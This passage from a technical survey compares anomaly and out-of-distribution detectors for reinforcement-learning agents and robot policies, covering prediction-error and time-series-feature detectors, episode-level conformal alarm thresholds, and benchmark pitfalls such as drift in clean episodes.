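| ARNO, Reacher | light | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.81 / 0.50 | 0.67 / 0.60 |
| | medium | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.84 / 0.51 | 0.91 / 0.63 |
| | strong | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.53 / 0.53 | 0.87 / 0.50 | 0.97 / 0.61 |
| ARNS, CartPole | light | 0.66 / 0.66 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.73 / 0.73 |
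| | medium | 0.68 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.80 |
| | strong | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.68 / 0.70 | 0.59 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.77 |
| ARNS, Reacher | light | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.52 / 0.51 | 0.56 / 0.62 |
| | medium | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.70 |
| | strong | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.50 | 0.55 / 0.67 |

DEXTER did best in 30 of the 32 comparisons. PEDM did best in the other two, both on Reacher with 1-step correlation, under light observation noise (0.81 against 0.67) and medium state noise (0.55 against 0.51). With a cumulative-sum alarm, PEDM also detected the light observation noise sooner, after 21 steps on average compared with 61 for DEXTER.

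PEDM's AUROC on ARTS is about 0.5, as expected from the design of the test. A model trained on independent noise can do no better than predict the same distribution at every step, so its error depends only on the size of the noise, which doesn't change. In the 2-step tests on Reacher, neighbouring noise values similarly remain uncorrelated. A model that uses one transition at a time therefore has almost nothing to detect, and PEDM scores between 0.50 and 0.55.

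Nasvytis and colleagues did not test any classifier method. They could have tested MSP, since the CartPole and Acrobot agents were PPO policies, which output action probabilities. MSP on single observations would probably have done badly on ARTS, where each value looks normal on its own, but the result would have been a useful reference point.

They also ran both detectors on the five faults from the PEDM paper, using CartPole and Reacher. PEDM did better on nine of the ten severe faults, and DEXTER on nine of the ten minor ones. The suggested reason is that DEXTER needs a longer stretch of data. But DEXTER also did better on the minor version of a fault than on the severe version in nine out of ten cases, which that doesn't explain. On CartPole, for instance, its AUROC was 0.75 for slightly noisy actions and 0.55 for very noisy ones.

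A likelier explanation is that Nasvytis and colleagues report the larger of AUROC and one minus AUROC, so a detector that ranks faulty steps as more normal than clean ones still gets a good score. Under this rule, the isolation forest's 0.23 for minor CartPole faults in the PEDM paper would become 0.77, close to DEXTER's 0.72 to 0.76 on the same faults. DEXTER may therefore be detecting the unsteady start of each episode rather than the fault. Someone running the detector also can't choose the better direction after seeing the results.

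The noise tests use the same convention, but most of them are more convincing because DEXTER's AUROC usually rises with the strength of the noise. They show a real weakness of one-step prediction, but not that DEXTER is better in general at detecting small faults.

### Are two statistics enough?

Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace DEXTER's 794 statistics per coordinate with two and keep the isolation forests. One is the mean. The other is a kernel similarity, which measures how close the latest value $x_{10}$ is to the other nine in the window:

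$$k = c \cdot \exp\left(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{9} (x_{10} - x_i)^2\right)$$

With $c = 1.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 10$, ten equal readings give a similarity of 1.5, which falls to 0.61 if the last reading jumps by 1. Aljaafari and colleagues' abstract describes DEEDEE as using an episode-wide mean and a similarity to a summary of the training data. Their algorithm instead computes both statistics within a ten-step window, so a detector built from the abstract would differ from theirs.

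They compared DEEDEE with PEDM, DEXTER and the two changepoint detectors, again without a classifier method. On the CartPole and Reacher noise tests, DEEDEE's average AUROC was 0.86 for observation noise and 0.79 for state noise, compared with 0.81 and 0.70 for DEXTER. Most of the gain came from Reacher, and on CartPole it was about two points. They claim that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 observation-noise tests, but their results include one loss, on Reacher with strong 1-step noise (0.82 against 0.87). DEEDEE took about 2 seconds to train, PEDM 4 minutes and DEXTER 20 minutes.

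Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that many kinds of anomaly change a few simple statistics. They don't explain why DEEDEE detects correlated noise when neither of its statistics is "time-related". Both statistics depend on correlation because they are computed from consecutive values. Suppose the noise has a variance of 1 and each value has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before. The mean of ten such values has a standard deviation of 0.92, compared with 0.32 for independent values. The expected sum of squared differences in the similarity is 3.9 instead of 18. The mean alone can also detect the fault in the two-state machine. If A counts as −1 and B as 1, the fault raises the standard deviation of a ten-step mean from 0.12 to 0.74.

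Two statistics can therefore be enough when a fault changes the pattern of individual coordinates, as in the noise tests. But DEEDEE and DEXTER score each coordinate separately, so neither can detect a fault that changes only the relation between coordinates. Suppose a robot's two wheel speeds normally rise and fall together, but after a fault each follows its usual pattern independently of the other. Both detectors would have an AUROC of 0.5, while Mahalanobis distance on single observations could detect the fault. DEEDEE and DEXTER also don't use actions, so they would miss the machine that stops obeying random commands.

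The results on the faults from the PEDM paper give the claim less support. On Reacher, DEEDEE's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.72 for severe faults, while PEDM scored at least 0.95 on four of the five. For four of the five kinds of fault, DEEDEE had the same AUROC for the minor and the severe version. A detector that responded to the fault would be unlikely to score the same on a 1% change and a change many times as large, so here too DEEDEE may be separating early steps from late ones. The similarity alone scored 0.50 to 0.55 on these faults, so nearly all of the result came from the mean. The mean would change as the arm settles into a different position during the episode.

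DEEDEE also has a setting, $\sigma$, that Aljaafari and colleagues tuned on 100 extra episodes. If those episodes contained the anomalies used in the test, the comparison with DEXTER is unfair. The constant $c$ needs no tuning, because multiplying a statistic by a constant doesn't change how an isolation forest splits it.

### Hard-to-predict steps and fixed windows

A large prediction error can mean that something is wrong or only that the step was hard to predict. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a model's errors typically rise late in an episode and near contacts, such as a robot's foot touching the ground. If a lander's normal error is 0.01 in the air and 0.5 at touchdown, a fault that triples the error in the air raises it only to 0.03, far below the error of an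 ordinary landing. PEDM's minimum reduces this problem only if its samples cover the normal outcomes. A network that predicts one precise landing speed when several are possible will give normal landings high scores.

Window statistics depend on the length of the window. A ten-step window can't show an oscillation that takes 100 steps, and just after a fault begins, most of the window still contains normal data. With cumulative-sum alarms, PEDM detected CartPole's severe faults in 1 to 3 steps on average, while DEXTER took at least 50. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest using windows of several lengths and combining DEXTER with PEDM.

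Averaging over coordinates can also weaken the signal from a fault. If one of 17 coordinates has a faulty sensor and its score rises by 0.3, the overall score rises by less than 0.02. Aljaafari and colleagues note this risk for both DEXTER and DEEDEE and call for tests in higher dimensions. Taking the largest score among the coordinates would preserve the signal, but it would also raise a false alarm whenever any one of the 17 looked unusual by chance.

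## Setting an alarm threshold over an episode

A detector raises an alarm when an input's score crosses a chosen threshold. For separate photographs, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal inputs may be acceptable, because each false alarm affects only one photograph. But an agent's detector applies its threshold at every step, and a single false alarm can end the whole episode, for example by making a drone land.

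### False alarms per step and per episode

At a false-positive rate of 5% per step, a clean episode of 500 steps brings 25 false alarms on average. If the steps are independent and each has a false-alarm probability of $p$, the chance of at least one false alarm in $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1 - p)^T$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $T = 500$, the chance of at least one false alarm in the episode is practically 1. Keeping that chance at 5% requires a $p$ of about 0.0001, or one step in ten thousand. The chi-squared threshold for Atari policies has the same problem, since it limits false alarms per state rather than over the whole episode.

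Successive scores are usually correlated, which doesn't change the average of 25 false alarms but does change how they are spread over episodes. In the extreme case where the score stays constant throughout each episode, 5% of clean episodes have 500 false alarms each and the rest have none, so a 5% rate per step is also a 5% rate per episode. If the score instead changes every ten steps, an episode has 50 independent values, and a per-step rate of about 0.001 gives a 5% rate per episode. A per-step rate of 0.0001 keeps the per-episode rate at or below 5% however the scores are correlated, because the chance of any false alarm can't exceed the sum of the chances at each step, 500 × 0.0001 = 5%. But it may be far stricter than necessary, and a stricter threshold misses more faults.

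### From a percentile to a cumulative sum

The simplest procedure is to pool the scores from all clean steps and use a high percentile as the threshold. Mittag and colleagues do this for most of the detectors in OOD-RL-Bench. For a false-alarm rate of 0.0001 per step, the threshold must be the 99.99th percentile. Twenty clean episodes of 500 steps give only 10,000 scores, so this threshold depends almost entirely on the highest one.

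A better procedure is to record the maximum score of each clean episode and set the threshold from those maxima. With 100 clean episodes, a threshold between the fifth and sixth highest maxima would have caused a false alarm in five of them. This accounts for correlation between steps within an episode, because each episode contributes only one number. But the clean episodes must be as long as the ones the agent will face, because the maximum tends to increase with the number of steps. For independent standard Gaussian scores, it averages 2.5 over 100 steps and 3.0 over 500.

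Unlike these two procedures, a moving average uses the fact that many faults persist. Suppose normal scores are 1, a fault raises them to 2, and the detector raises an alarm when the average of the last ten scores exceeds 1.5. A single score of 5 raises the average only to 1.4, which is too low to trigger an alarm, but the fault triggers one on its sixth step. Averaging works less well on correlated scores, because their average varies more than that of independent scores.

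The cumulative-sum rule doesn't need a fixed window. Mittag and colleagues trace it to a 1954 paper by Page and write it as

$$g_t = \max(0,\ g_{t-1} + e_t - \nu - k)$$

where $e_t$ is the score at step $t$, $\nu$ is its mean on clean data and $k$ is a slack that absorbs small deviations. The alarm sounds when $g_t$ reaches a threshold. Take a reference mean of 1, a slack of 0.5 and an alarm at 5. A normal score of 1 would lower the sum by 0.5, but the sum can't go below 0, so it stays there. When a fault raises the scores to 2, each step adds 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the sum reaches 5 after 10 steps. A fault that raises the scores to 4 adds 2.5 per step and causes an alarm after two. One that raises them only to 1.4 never causes an alarm if the scores stay constant, because the slack absorbs it.

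The slack of 0.5 is half the size of the shift from 1 to 2, and there is a reason for that choice. If the scores are independent Gaussians with variance 1, the logarithm of the ratio between the density of a score under the fault and its density in normal operation is

$$\log \frac{p(e_t \mid \text{mean } 2)}{p(e_t \mid \text{mean } 1)} = \frac{(e_t - 1)^2 - (e_t - 2)^2}{2} = e_t - 1.5$$

which is exactly what the rule adds at each step. The sum therefore measures the accumulated evidence for a fault, and resetting it at 0 lets the fault begin at any time. Nasvytis and colleagues apply a cumulative sum to DEXTER's scores in its sequential variant.

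Correlated scores cause trouble here too. If a lander hovers for 50 steps in a rare but normal position and scores 1.6 throughout, the sum grows by 0.1 per step and reaches 5. The sum also falls slowly. If a fault raises it to 50 and then disappears, the sum takes 90 more steps to return to 5, unless the operator resets it. This may partly explain the many false alarms that Danesh and Fern's detector raised with such a rule.

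### Conformal calibration on episode maxima

The threshold of 5 in the example was arbitrary. The conformal method that Zhang and colleagues apply to single states in MDX can also set a threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate per episode. It works for any of these scores, including a moving average or a cumulative sum:

1. Run the finished detector on $n$ clean episodes that played no part in training it.
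2. Record the maximum score $M_i$ of each episode.
3. Sort the maxima from lowest to highest and use the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate allowed per episode.

The guarantee assumes that the new clean episode is exchangeable with the $n$ recorded ones. Its maximum is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n + 1$ maxima. With 99 recorded episodes and $\alpha = 0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest maximum, and the new maximum exceeds it only if it ranks in the top five of the 100. The assumption allows any dependence between steps within an episode.

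Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with a finite threshold takes at least 19 clean episodes. With 19, the threshold is the highest of the episode maxima, and a new clean episode exceeds it with a probability of at most 1/20, or 5%. With 18, the same choice guarantees only 1/19, or 5.3%. By the formula, the threshold would be the 19th of 18 maxima, which doesn't exist, so only an infinite threshold guarantees 5%.

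A threshold set from only 19 episodes can be unreliable, because the 5% is an average over all the sets of episodes someone might have recorded. An unlucky set gives a threshold that is too low. With 19 episodes, there is a 14% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above 10%. With 99 episodes, the chance is about 2.5%.

A single threshold for the whole episode also has to be high enough to allow for hard-to-predict steps such as a lander's touchdown, so it can miss faults in the air. Functional conformal prediction lets the threshold vary with time. It uses some of the clean episodes to compute the mean score $\mu_t$ and a typical spread $s_t$ at each step. It uses the rest to choose $h$, the number of spreads above the mean that a clean episode may reach at its worst step. The threshold is $\mu_t + h s_t$. Suppose the mean score is 0.1 in the air and 2 at touchdown, with spreads of 0.05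 and 0.5. With $h = 1.5$, the thresholds are 0.175 and 2.75, so the detector catches a fault that raises the score in the air to 1 and raises no alarm during an ordinary landing.

For a 5% rate, all 19 episodes must be used to set $h$, and estimating the mean and spread requires additional episodes. The method also works best if clean episodes go through the same phases at the same times. If some landers touch down at step 200 and others at step 300, the mean mixes the two groups and the spread is large throughout.

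Both versions take so little computing time that speed is no reason to prefer one. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, a 2026 paper on robot policies, reports 0.1 milliseconds for calibration on maxima and 0.7 milliseconds for the functional method.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed anomalies. A detector that ignored its input and raised an alarm at random in 5% of episodes would satisfy it, but would catch only 5% of faults. The limit applies to each episode, so a robot may still raise five false alarms in a day of 100 clean episodes.

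The guarantee no longer holds when the new episodes aren't exchangeable with the recorded ones. Retraining the policy changes the states it visits, so the operator needs new clean episodes. Worn joints, a new season or a different task can have the same effect even though nothing is broken. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), which monitors robot policies, states that its guarantee assumes exchangeability and that runs from unseen tasks aren't available for calibration. It reports that scores on successful runs looked similar for seen and unseen tasks. This is empirical support for using the threshold on unseen tasks, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to them. The paper's main results average over false-alarm rates of 15, 20 and 25% per successful run, which many operators would find too high.

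### A guarantee for single transitions

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) combine a learned transition model with conformal calibration in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. Their detector, COTD, uses five conditional variational autoencoders. Each one encodes and reconstructs the next state, given the current state, and its score is the squared reconstruction error. To calibrate the detector, they pool the errors of all five networks on clean transitions and sort them. A new transition counts as OOD if all five of its errors exceed the error at a chosen position in the sorted list.

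They tested it on LunarLander, Ant (a four-legged robot), Pendulum and CartPole, with 2,000 episodes each. Half of the episodes were unaltered, a quarter had random changes to the agent's actions, and a quarter had new values for parameters such as gravity or mass. These are the AUROCs for the two kinds of change:

| Environment | Change | COTD | PEDM | DEXTER | DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
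| LunarLander | parameters | 0.714 | 0.632 | 0.581 | 0.548 |
| | actions | 0.809 | 0.663 | 0.733 | – |
| Ant | parameters | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.512 | 0.641 |
| | actions | 0.768 | 0.744 | 0.829 | – |
| Pendulum | parameters | 0.696 | 0.700 | 0.579 | 0.625 |
| | actions | 0.770 | 0.712 | 0.814 | – |
| CartPole | parameters | 0.737 | 0.647 | 0.633 | 0.750 |
| | actions | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.779 | – |

COTD is best in only three of the eight rows, but it is close to the best in the others, so it has the best average over the two kinds of change. The comparison also included a dropout-based detector of Q-value uncertainty, but none based on softmax probabilities or classifier features. The new parameter values came from ranges that include the training value, so some of the altered episodes were barely changed, which limits every detector's AUROC.

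The claimed guarantee is less convincing than these results. Prashant and colleagues say that their calibration guarantees a true-positive rate of $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ sets the position in the sorted list. But the list contains only errors from clean transitions, which don't determine how large the errors on anomalous transitions will be. The guarantee fails if a fault leaves the errors unchanged or makes them smaller.

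The false-alarm rate is also very high. For a claimed true-positive rate of 95%, $\delta$ is 0.05 and the threshold is the 5th percentile of the clean errors. A clean transition therefore exceeds the threshold on any one network 95% of the time. It exceeds the threshold on all five networks 77% of the time if their errors are independent, and 95% of the time if they are identical. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that the false-positive rate is high and use several networks to reduce it. The AUROCs don't depend on this choice of threshold, but a working alarm does. The clean errors can support only a limit on false alarms, and that limit would apply to single transitions, of which an agent makes 500 in an episode.

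### Robots that fold towels

Research on robot policies has gone further in calibrating whole episodes. Most of these policies learn from human demonstrations rather than rewards, but they face the same problem of repeated decisions. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses only successful runs to calibrate OOD scores with a time-varying band at a 5% false-alarm rate. The paper's appendix prints the deviation from the mean with the wrong sign for an upper limit; the correct deviation is the score minus the mean.

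They used four simulated tasks, such as placing a square nut on a rod, and two real ones, in which a two-armed robot folds a red towel or wipes up a spill. To create unfamiliar conditions, they moved the simulated camera up by 10 centimetres during a run. In the folding task, they crumpled the towel and put a blue spatula beside it. In the spill task, they gave the robot a green towel after training it only with white and grey ones. They labelled the test runs by whether the robot failed at the task, regardless of the conditions.

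The two main baselines came from earlier robotics papers. STAC samples 256 action sequences at each step and measures how much they differ from those of the previous step. PCA-kmeans measures the distance from an observation's visual features to the nearest of 64 cluster centres, much like a feature score for a classifier. Xu and colleagues also adapted a density model, a Bayesian classifier that treats the clusters as class labels, and random network distillation (RND). RND trains one network to imitate a fixed random network on normal data and uses its error as the score. They left out ensembles because of the computation they require, and the comparison does not include MSP, energy score or Mahalanobis distance.

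The new score, logpZO, uses a flow that turns normal observations into Gaussian noise. A new observation's score is the squared length of its noise vector, without the volume term that caused trouble for image flows. logpZO was the most consistent of the scores and took about 0.04 seconds per step, compared with 1.45 for STAC.

The best score in each test had an average balanced accuracy of about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm, so guessing gives 50%. If the false-alarm rate were exactly 5%, a detector with 76% balanced accuracy would catch 57% of failures. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the best score was chosen after the results were known.

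Enough clean episodes were also hard to collect in the real-robot tests. Five of the eight calibrations used between 12 and 18 successful runs to set the width of the band. With 12 runs, the lowest false-alarm rate that conformal calibration can guarantee is 1/13, or 7.7%, which is above the stated 5%.

When Xu and colleagues calibrated the band under familiar conditions and then changed the towel or its starting position, most detectors got worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Calibrating on successful runs from the new conditions helped, but those runs must be available in advance. The band from familiar conditions still worked after the simulated camera moved.

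They also gave STAC a time-varying threshold in place of its constant one, and it then raised alarms earlier in all eight simulated tests and had a better weighted accuracy in five. On the nut task under familiar conditions, the average detection time fell from 352 steps to 119. Successful runs there took 151 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 20. An alarm at step 352 is of little use, since a timer set to 200 steps would have caught most of the same failures sooner.

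That timer would be a good baseline for all such tests. A failed run usually continues until time runs out, so a detector's score has more chances to cross the threshold. If the score were pure noise, a detector that flags 5% of 100-step runs would flag 23% of 500-step runs.

For scores closer to those of a classifier, *SAFE* (2025) is more informative. It studies vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Two of its policies, OpenVLA and π0-FAST, produce each action as a series of tokens chosen from a fixed vocabulary, so every token has a softmax probability. The paper's own detector is a small network that learns to predict failure from the policy's features, using both successful and failed runs. These are the AUROCs in per cent for detecting failed runs on ten simulated tasks, three of which were held out as unseen:

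| Score | OpenVLA, seen | OpenVLA, unseen | π0-FAST, seen | π0-FAST, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability (better of two versions) | 50.3 | 53.8 | 61.3 | 69.4 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 62.0 | 58.9 | 93.6 | 83.8 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 67.1 | 69.5 | 92.1 | 84.6 |
| SAFE, recurrent version | 70.2 | 72.5 | 93.0 | 84.5 |

Token probability, the nearest equivalent of MSP, performs close to chance on OpenVLA and far worse than the feature scores on π0-FAST. Nearest-neighbour distance does about as well as SAFE on π0-FAST. A new failure detector could therefore look much better than it is if it isn't compared with nearest-neighbour distance.

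Recent papers still use both feature scores and functional conformal thresholds. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines Mahalanobis distance on the last layer with a check for inconsistent action sequences. *FailureSpot* (2026) and *SAFECAST* (2026) set time-varying thresholds from successful runs.

### Unfamiliar, or about to fail?

The green towel was unfamiliar to the robot, but one of the two policies still cleaned up the spill in 76% of 50 runs. A detector that flagged every green towel would have wrongly predicted failure in about three-quarters of those runs. Policies can also fail under familiar conditions. On the hardest simulated task, assembling a frame, the policy failed in 23% of runs under familiar conditions, so a detector that flagged only unfamiliar conditions would miss many failures.

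*SAFE* argues that treating every unseen scenario as a failure is too restrictive for policies meant to take on new tasks. In one of its experiments, with another policy and simulator, Mahalanobis distance detected failures with an AUROC of 88.4% on seen tasks but only 52.8% on unseen ones. On the unseen tasks, unfamiliarity barely distinguished failed runs from successful ones.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, try to separate the two with FIPER, a detector that raises an alarm only if the recent observations look unfamiliar and the policy is also uncertain about its actions. RND on the policy's features measures unfamiliarity, and the entropy of a batch of sampled actions measures uncertainty. FIPER sums each score over a sliding window and compares it with its own conformal threshold. It uses entropy rather than variance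 because a policy may have two good options, such as passing a pillar on either side. The sampled actions then fall into two tight groups, which have high variance but fairly low entropy.

Requiring both signs can't increase the false-alarm rate, because each sign alone would also have raised every combined alarm. But it can increase the number of missed failures, because the detector raises no alarm when a policy is confident and wrong in an unfamiliar state, or when it fails in a familiar one. Römer and colleagues report that FIPER predicts failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods across five simulated and real environments.

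An unfamiliar state alone justifies an alarm when nobody has tested the policy in such conditions and a failure would be hard to undo, as with a drone above a crowd. When failures do little harm, recording the state for later training may be enough. A likely failure justifies an alarm whether or not the state is familiar, provided there is still time to act.

If someone has measured how often the policy fails in the unfamiliar conditions, the robot can stop when that would save time on average. Suppose a failed run loses ten minutes, a stop loses one, and stopping always prevents the failure. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 10%, so the robot should stop for the green towel, where the chance is 24%. If a stop loses three minutes, the chance of failure would have to be above 30%, so the robot should carry on.

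The two kinds of alarm also need different clean episodes for calibration. Thresholds for detecting failure should come from successful runs, including any successes in new conditions. Thresholds for detecting unfamiliarity should come from all runs under familiar conditions, including failed ones, since a robot that drops a nut in its usual workspace may not have encountered anything new.

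## Comparing detectors on trajectories

A detector needs a threshold to raise an alarm, but most papers rank detectors by AUROC, which is computed from the scores without one. In a reinforcement-learning test, a fault usually begins partway through an episode. The obvious way to compute AUROC is to label the steps before the fault as normal and the later ones as anomalous. A detector that returned only the step number would then get a perfect AUROC of 1.0, because every anomalous step comes after every normal one.

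### Scores that drift in clean episodes

Real detectors can benefit from the same flaw, because many scores rise or fall over an episode even when nothing is wrong. Nasvytis and colleagues and Aljaafari and colleagues both compared late steps with early ones, so some of their results for very small faults may reflect the unsteady start of an episode. Tests on other kinds of time series have a related problem. In a well-known collection from Yahoo, many anomalies are near the end of the recording. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) points out that an algorithm that always flagged the last point would have an excellent chance of being right.

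In OOD-RL-Bench (July 2026), Mittag and colleagues measured the drift directly. They took fault-free LunarLander episodes, labeled them as if a fault had begun at step 166 of 500, and computed each detector's AUROC with these false labels. A detector whose score doesn't drift should get about 0.5. Their Lyapunov detector, which measures how fast the current trajectory moves away from the most similar stretch of the clean recordings, got 0.812. Five others, including PEDM and Mahalanobis distance, got between 0.64 and 0.68.

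Kernel density got 0.376, so its scores tend to fall during a clean episode. This may be because the lander ends up standing on the pad, a very common state in the recordings. Comparing late steps with early ones therefore makes most of these detectors look better than they are, but makes kernel density look worse.

Mittag and colleagues also report an adjusted AUROC, which is the ordinary AUROC minus the AUROC on clean episodes, plus 0.5. This figure can be badly wrong. For example, a detector that separates the faulty steps perfectly but has an AUROC of 0.8 on clean episodes gets an adjusted figure of 1.0 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.7. They use the figure only as a diagnostic and base their rankings on a different comparison.

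### The matched-time comparison

A matched-time comparison takes its normal examples from the late part of a clean episode:

1. Run the agent with a fault that begins at step $t^*$.
2. Run it again with the same random seed and no fault. If the fault only alters recorded observations, the unaltered recording serves as the second run.
3. Score both runs and keep only the scores from $t^*$ onwards.
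4. Compute the AUROC, with the faulty run's scores as positives and the clean run's as negatives.

The step counter now gives both runs the same scores, so its AUROC is 0.5. In OOD-RL-Bench, matching lowered the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC from 0.901 to 0.539 and PEDM's from 0.935 to 0.874. Nearly all of the Lyapunov detector's apparent success came from drift, but PEDM kept most of its advantage over chance.

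The matching is loose because the fourth step pools the scores. A faulty score at step 300 is compared with clean scores from every step after onset, not just the one at step 300. Suppose a detector's clean score rises by 1 per step and a fault adds 10 to every score. Each faulty score is then higher than the clean score at the same step, but the AUROC over 334 steps is only 0.53. Subtracting the average clean score for each step first raises the AUROC to 1.0. Drift can therefore still hide a detector's response to a fault, although it can no longer create the appearance of one.

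Only a simulator can repeat an episode without its fault. The nearest practical equivalent elsewhere is the time-varying threshold that Xu and colleagues and *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* calibrate on successful runs, because it compares each score with what is usual at that step.

### One lander, nine anomalies

OOD-RL-Bench uses one DQN policy that solved LunarLander with an average return of about 230. Mittag and colleagues fitted eight detectors to the same 30 clean episodes and tested them on 20 episodes per anomaly. They added the first five anomalies in the table to finished recordings, but applied the other four while the simulator was running, because a fault in the engines or the physics changes where the lander goes next.

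| Anomaly | Best detector | Matched-time AUROC | Its average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift of all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
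| Engine stuck on one command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
| Larger change of state at every step | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Larger change only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Change of state that grows over 200 steps | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

The time-series detector computes simple statistics over a window of recent steps, much as DEXTER does. Detectors that score single observations did well when the observations themselves moved away from the training data. On the sudden shift, for example, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.981, close to the result for kernel density.

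Both scores also did well on the stuck engine, where Mahalanobis distance reached 0.889. Neither score uses the actions, so they can't have detected the engine fault directly. A lander with a stuck engine soon gets into positions that are rare in the clean recordings, and the scores detect those positions. PEDM does use the actions, but the recorded action is the policy's command, not what the engine actually did.

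Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a real state from up to ten steps earlier. Two successive delayed observations also form a real transition, so only the action recorded with them is wrong. For example, the recording may show the main engine firing while the lander's speed changes as it did several steps ago, when the engine was off. PEDM can detect this mismatch only when the recorded action differs from the one that produced the transition.

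The low result for the main-engine fault can be explained more simply by the benchmark's labels, which mark every step after onset as anomalous, even when the main engine is off and nothing unusual happens. If the engine fires on 30% of steps, a detector that perfectly identifies individual faulty transitions ranks those steps above all clean ones and does no better than chance on the rest. Its AUROC is 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65, barely above PEDM's 0.636. A detector that averages over recent steps can do better, because high scores carry over to steps when the engine is off. So 0.636 doesn't necessarily mean that PEDM missed most of the faulty transitions.

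The five edited recordings don't show how a sensor fault would affect the policy's actions, because the policy acted on the true observations and only the detector received the altered ones. A real delay would make the policy act on old observations, and the lander might start to wobble, which would probably be easier to detect.

Difficulty also depends on how large the tester makes each anomaly. The AUROC of 0.927 for larger changes of state is for a severity of 0.8, which multiplies every change by 2.2. At a severity of 0.1, which multiplies every change by 1.15, PEDM's AUROC is 0.608. Comparing this anomaly with delayed observations is of little use unless the two severities are somehow equivalent.

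### Why the best-ranked detector raised its alarms so late

The eight detectors ranked as follows by their average results over the nine anomalies. FPR95 here counts anomalous steps as positive, so it is a false-alarm rate.

| Detector | Matched-time AUROC | FPR95 | Average delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
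| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

PEDM had the best AUROC but the longest delay, averaging 272 of the 334 steps after onset, with episodes without an alarm counted as 334. The delay was long because Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the highest score on held-out clean data, whereas for most detectors they used a high percentile of the clean scores. A fault in the air can therefore be easy to rank correctly but never set off the alarm, because its error stays below that of the hardest normal touchdown.

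On the anomaly that enlarges every change of state, the time-series detector had nearly the same AUROC as PEDM (0.899 against 0.927) but raised its alarm after 27 steps, compared with PEDM's 297. A different threshold might have changed this comparison considerably. In their next study, Mittag and colleagues set PEDM's threshold at the 95th percentile of clean scores, and its average delay was 12.5 steps. That average covers only four of the nine anomalies, in six environments, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

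Short delays can be misleading too. A threshold at the 95th percentile flags about 5% of clean steps. A detector that flagged 5% of steps at random would raise its first alarm about 20 steps after onset on average, so a delay of 12.5 steps is only slightly better. Delays are comparable only between detectors with the same false-alarm rate, preferably measured per episode.

### ACTI, step by step

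The follow-up study is *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility*, in which Mittag and colleagues propose a detector called ACTI. It is meant to keep hard-to-predict steps from looking anomalous. The idea comes from physics, where researchers compare the probability of a process with that of the same process run backwards. ACTI works as follows:

1. Train one network to predict the change from the current state to the next, given the action. Train a second to predict the change back from the next state to the current one, given the same action.
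2. Treat each network's errors as Gaussian, so that each gives every transition a likelihood, $q_f$ for forwards and $q_r$ for backwards.
3. Take the difference of the log-likelihoods:

$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) - \log q_r(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t)$$

4. Measure how far this is from its mean $\mu(t)$ at the same timestep of clean episodes, in standard deviations $\sigma(t)$:

$$z_t = \frac{|i_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

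5. Average the last 20 values of $z_t$.

Suppose the two log-likelihoods are −2 and −1 for a normal step in the air and −9 and −8 for a normal touchdown. The touchdown is much harder to predict, but the difference is −1 in both cases. If a fault occurs in the air and changes the values to −6 and −2, the difference becomes −4. If the difference has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on clean data, $z_t$ is 6.

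Mittag and colleagues compared ACTI with 14 other detectors, including DEXTER and three variants of ACTI, in six environments: LunarLander, Acrobot, three simulated running or walking robots, and a miniature version of the game Breakout. Breakout's observations are small grids of pixels, which a fixed random projection turns into 128 numbers. Mittag and colleagues trained ten policies in each environment and kept all of them, regardless of how well they performed.

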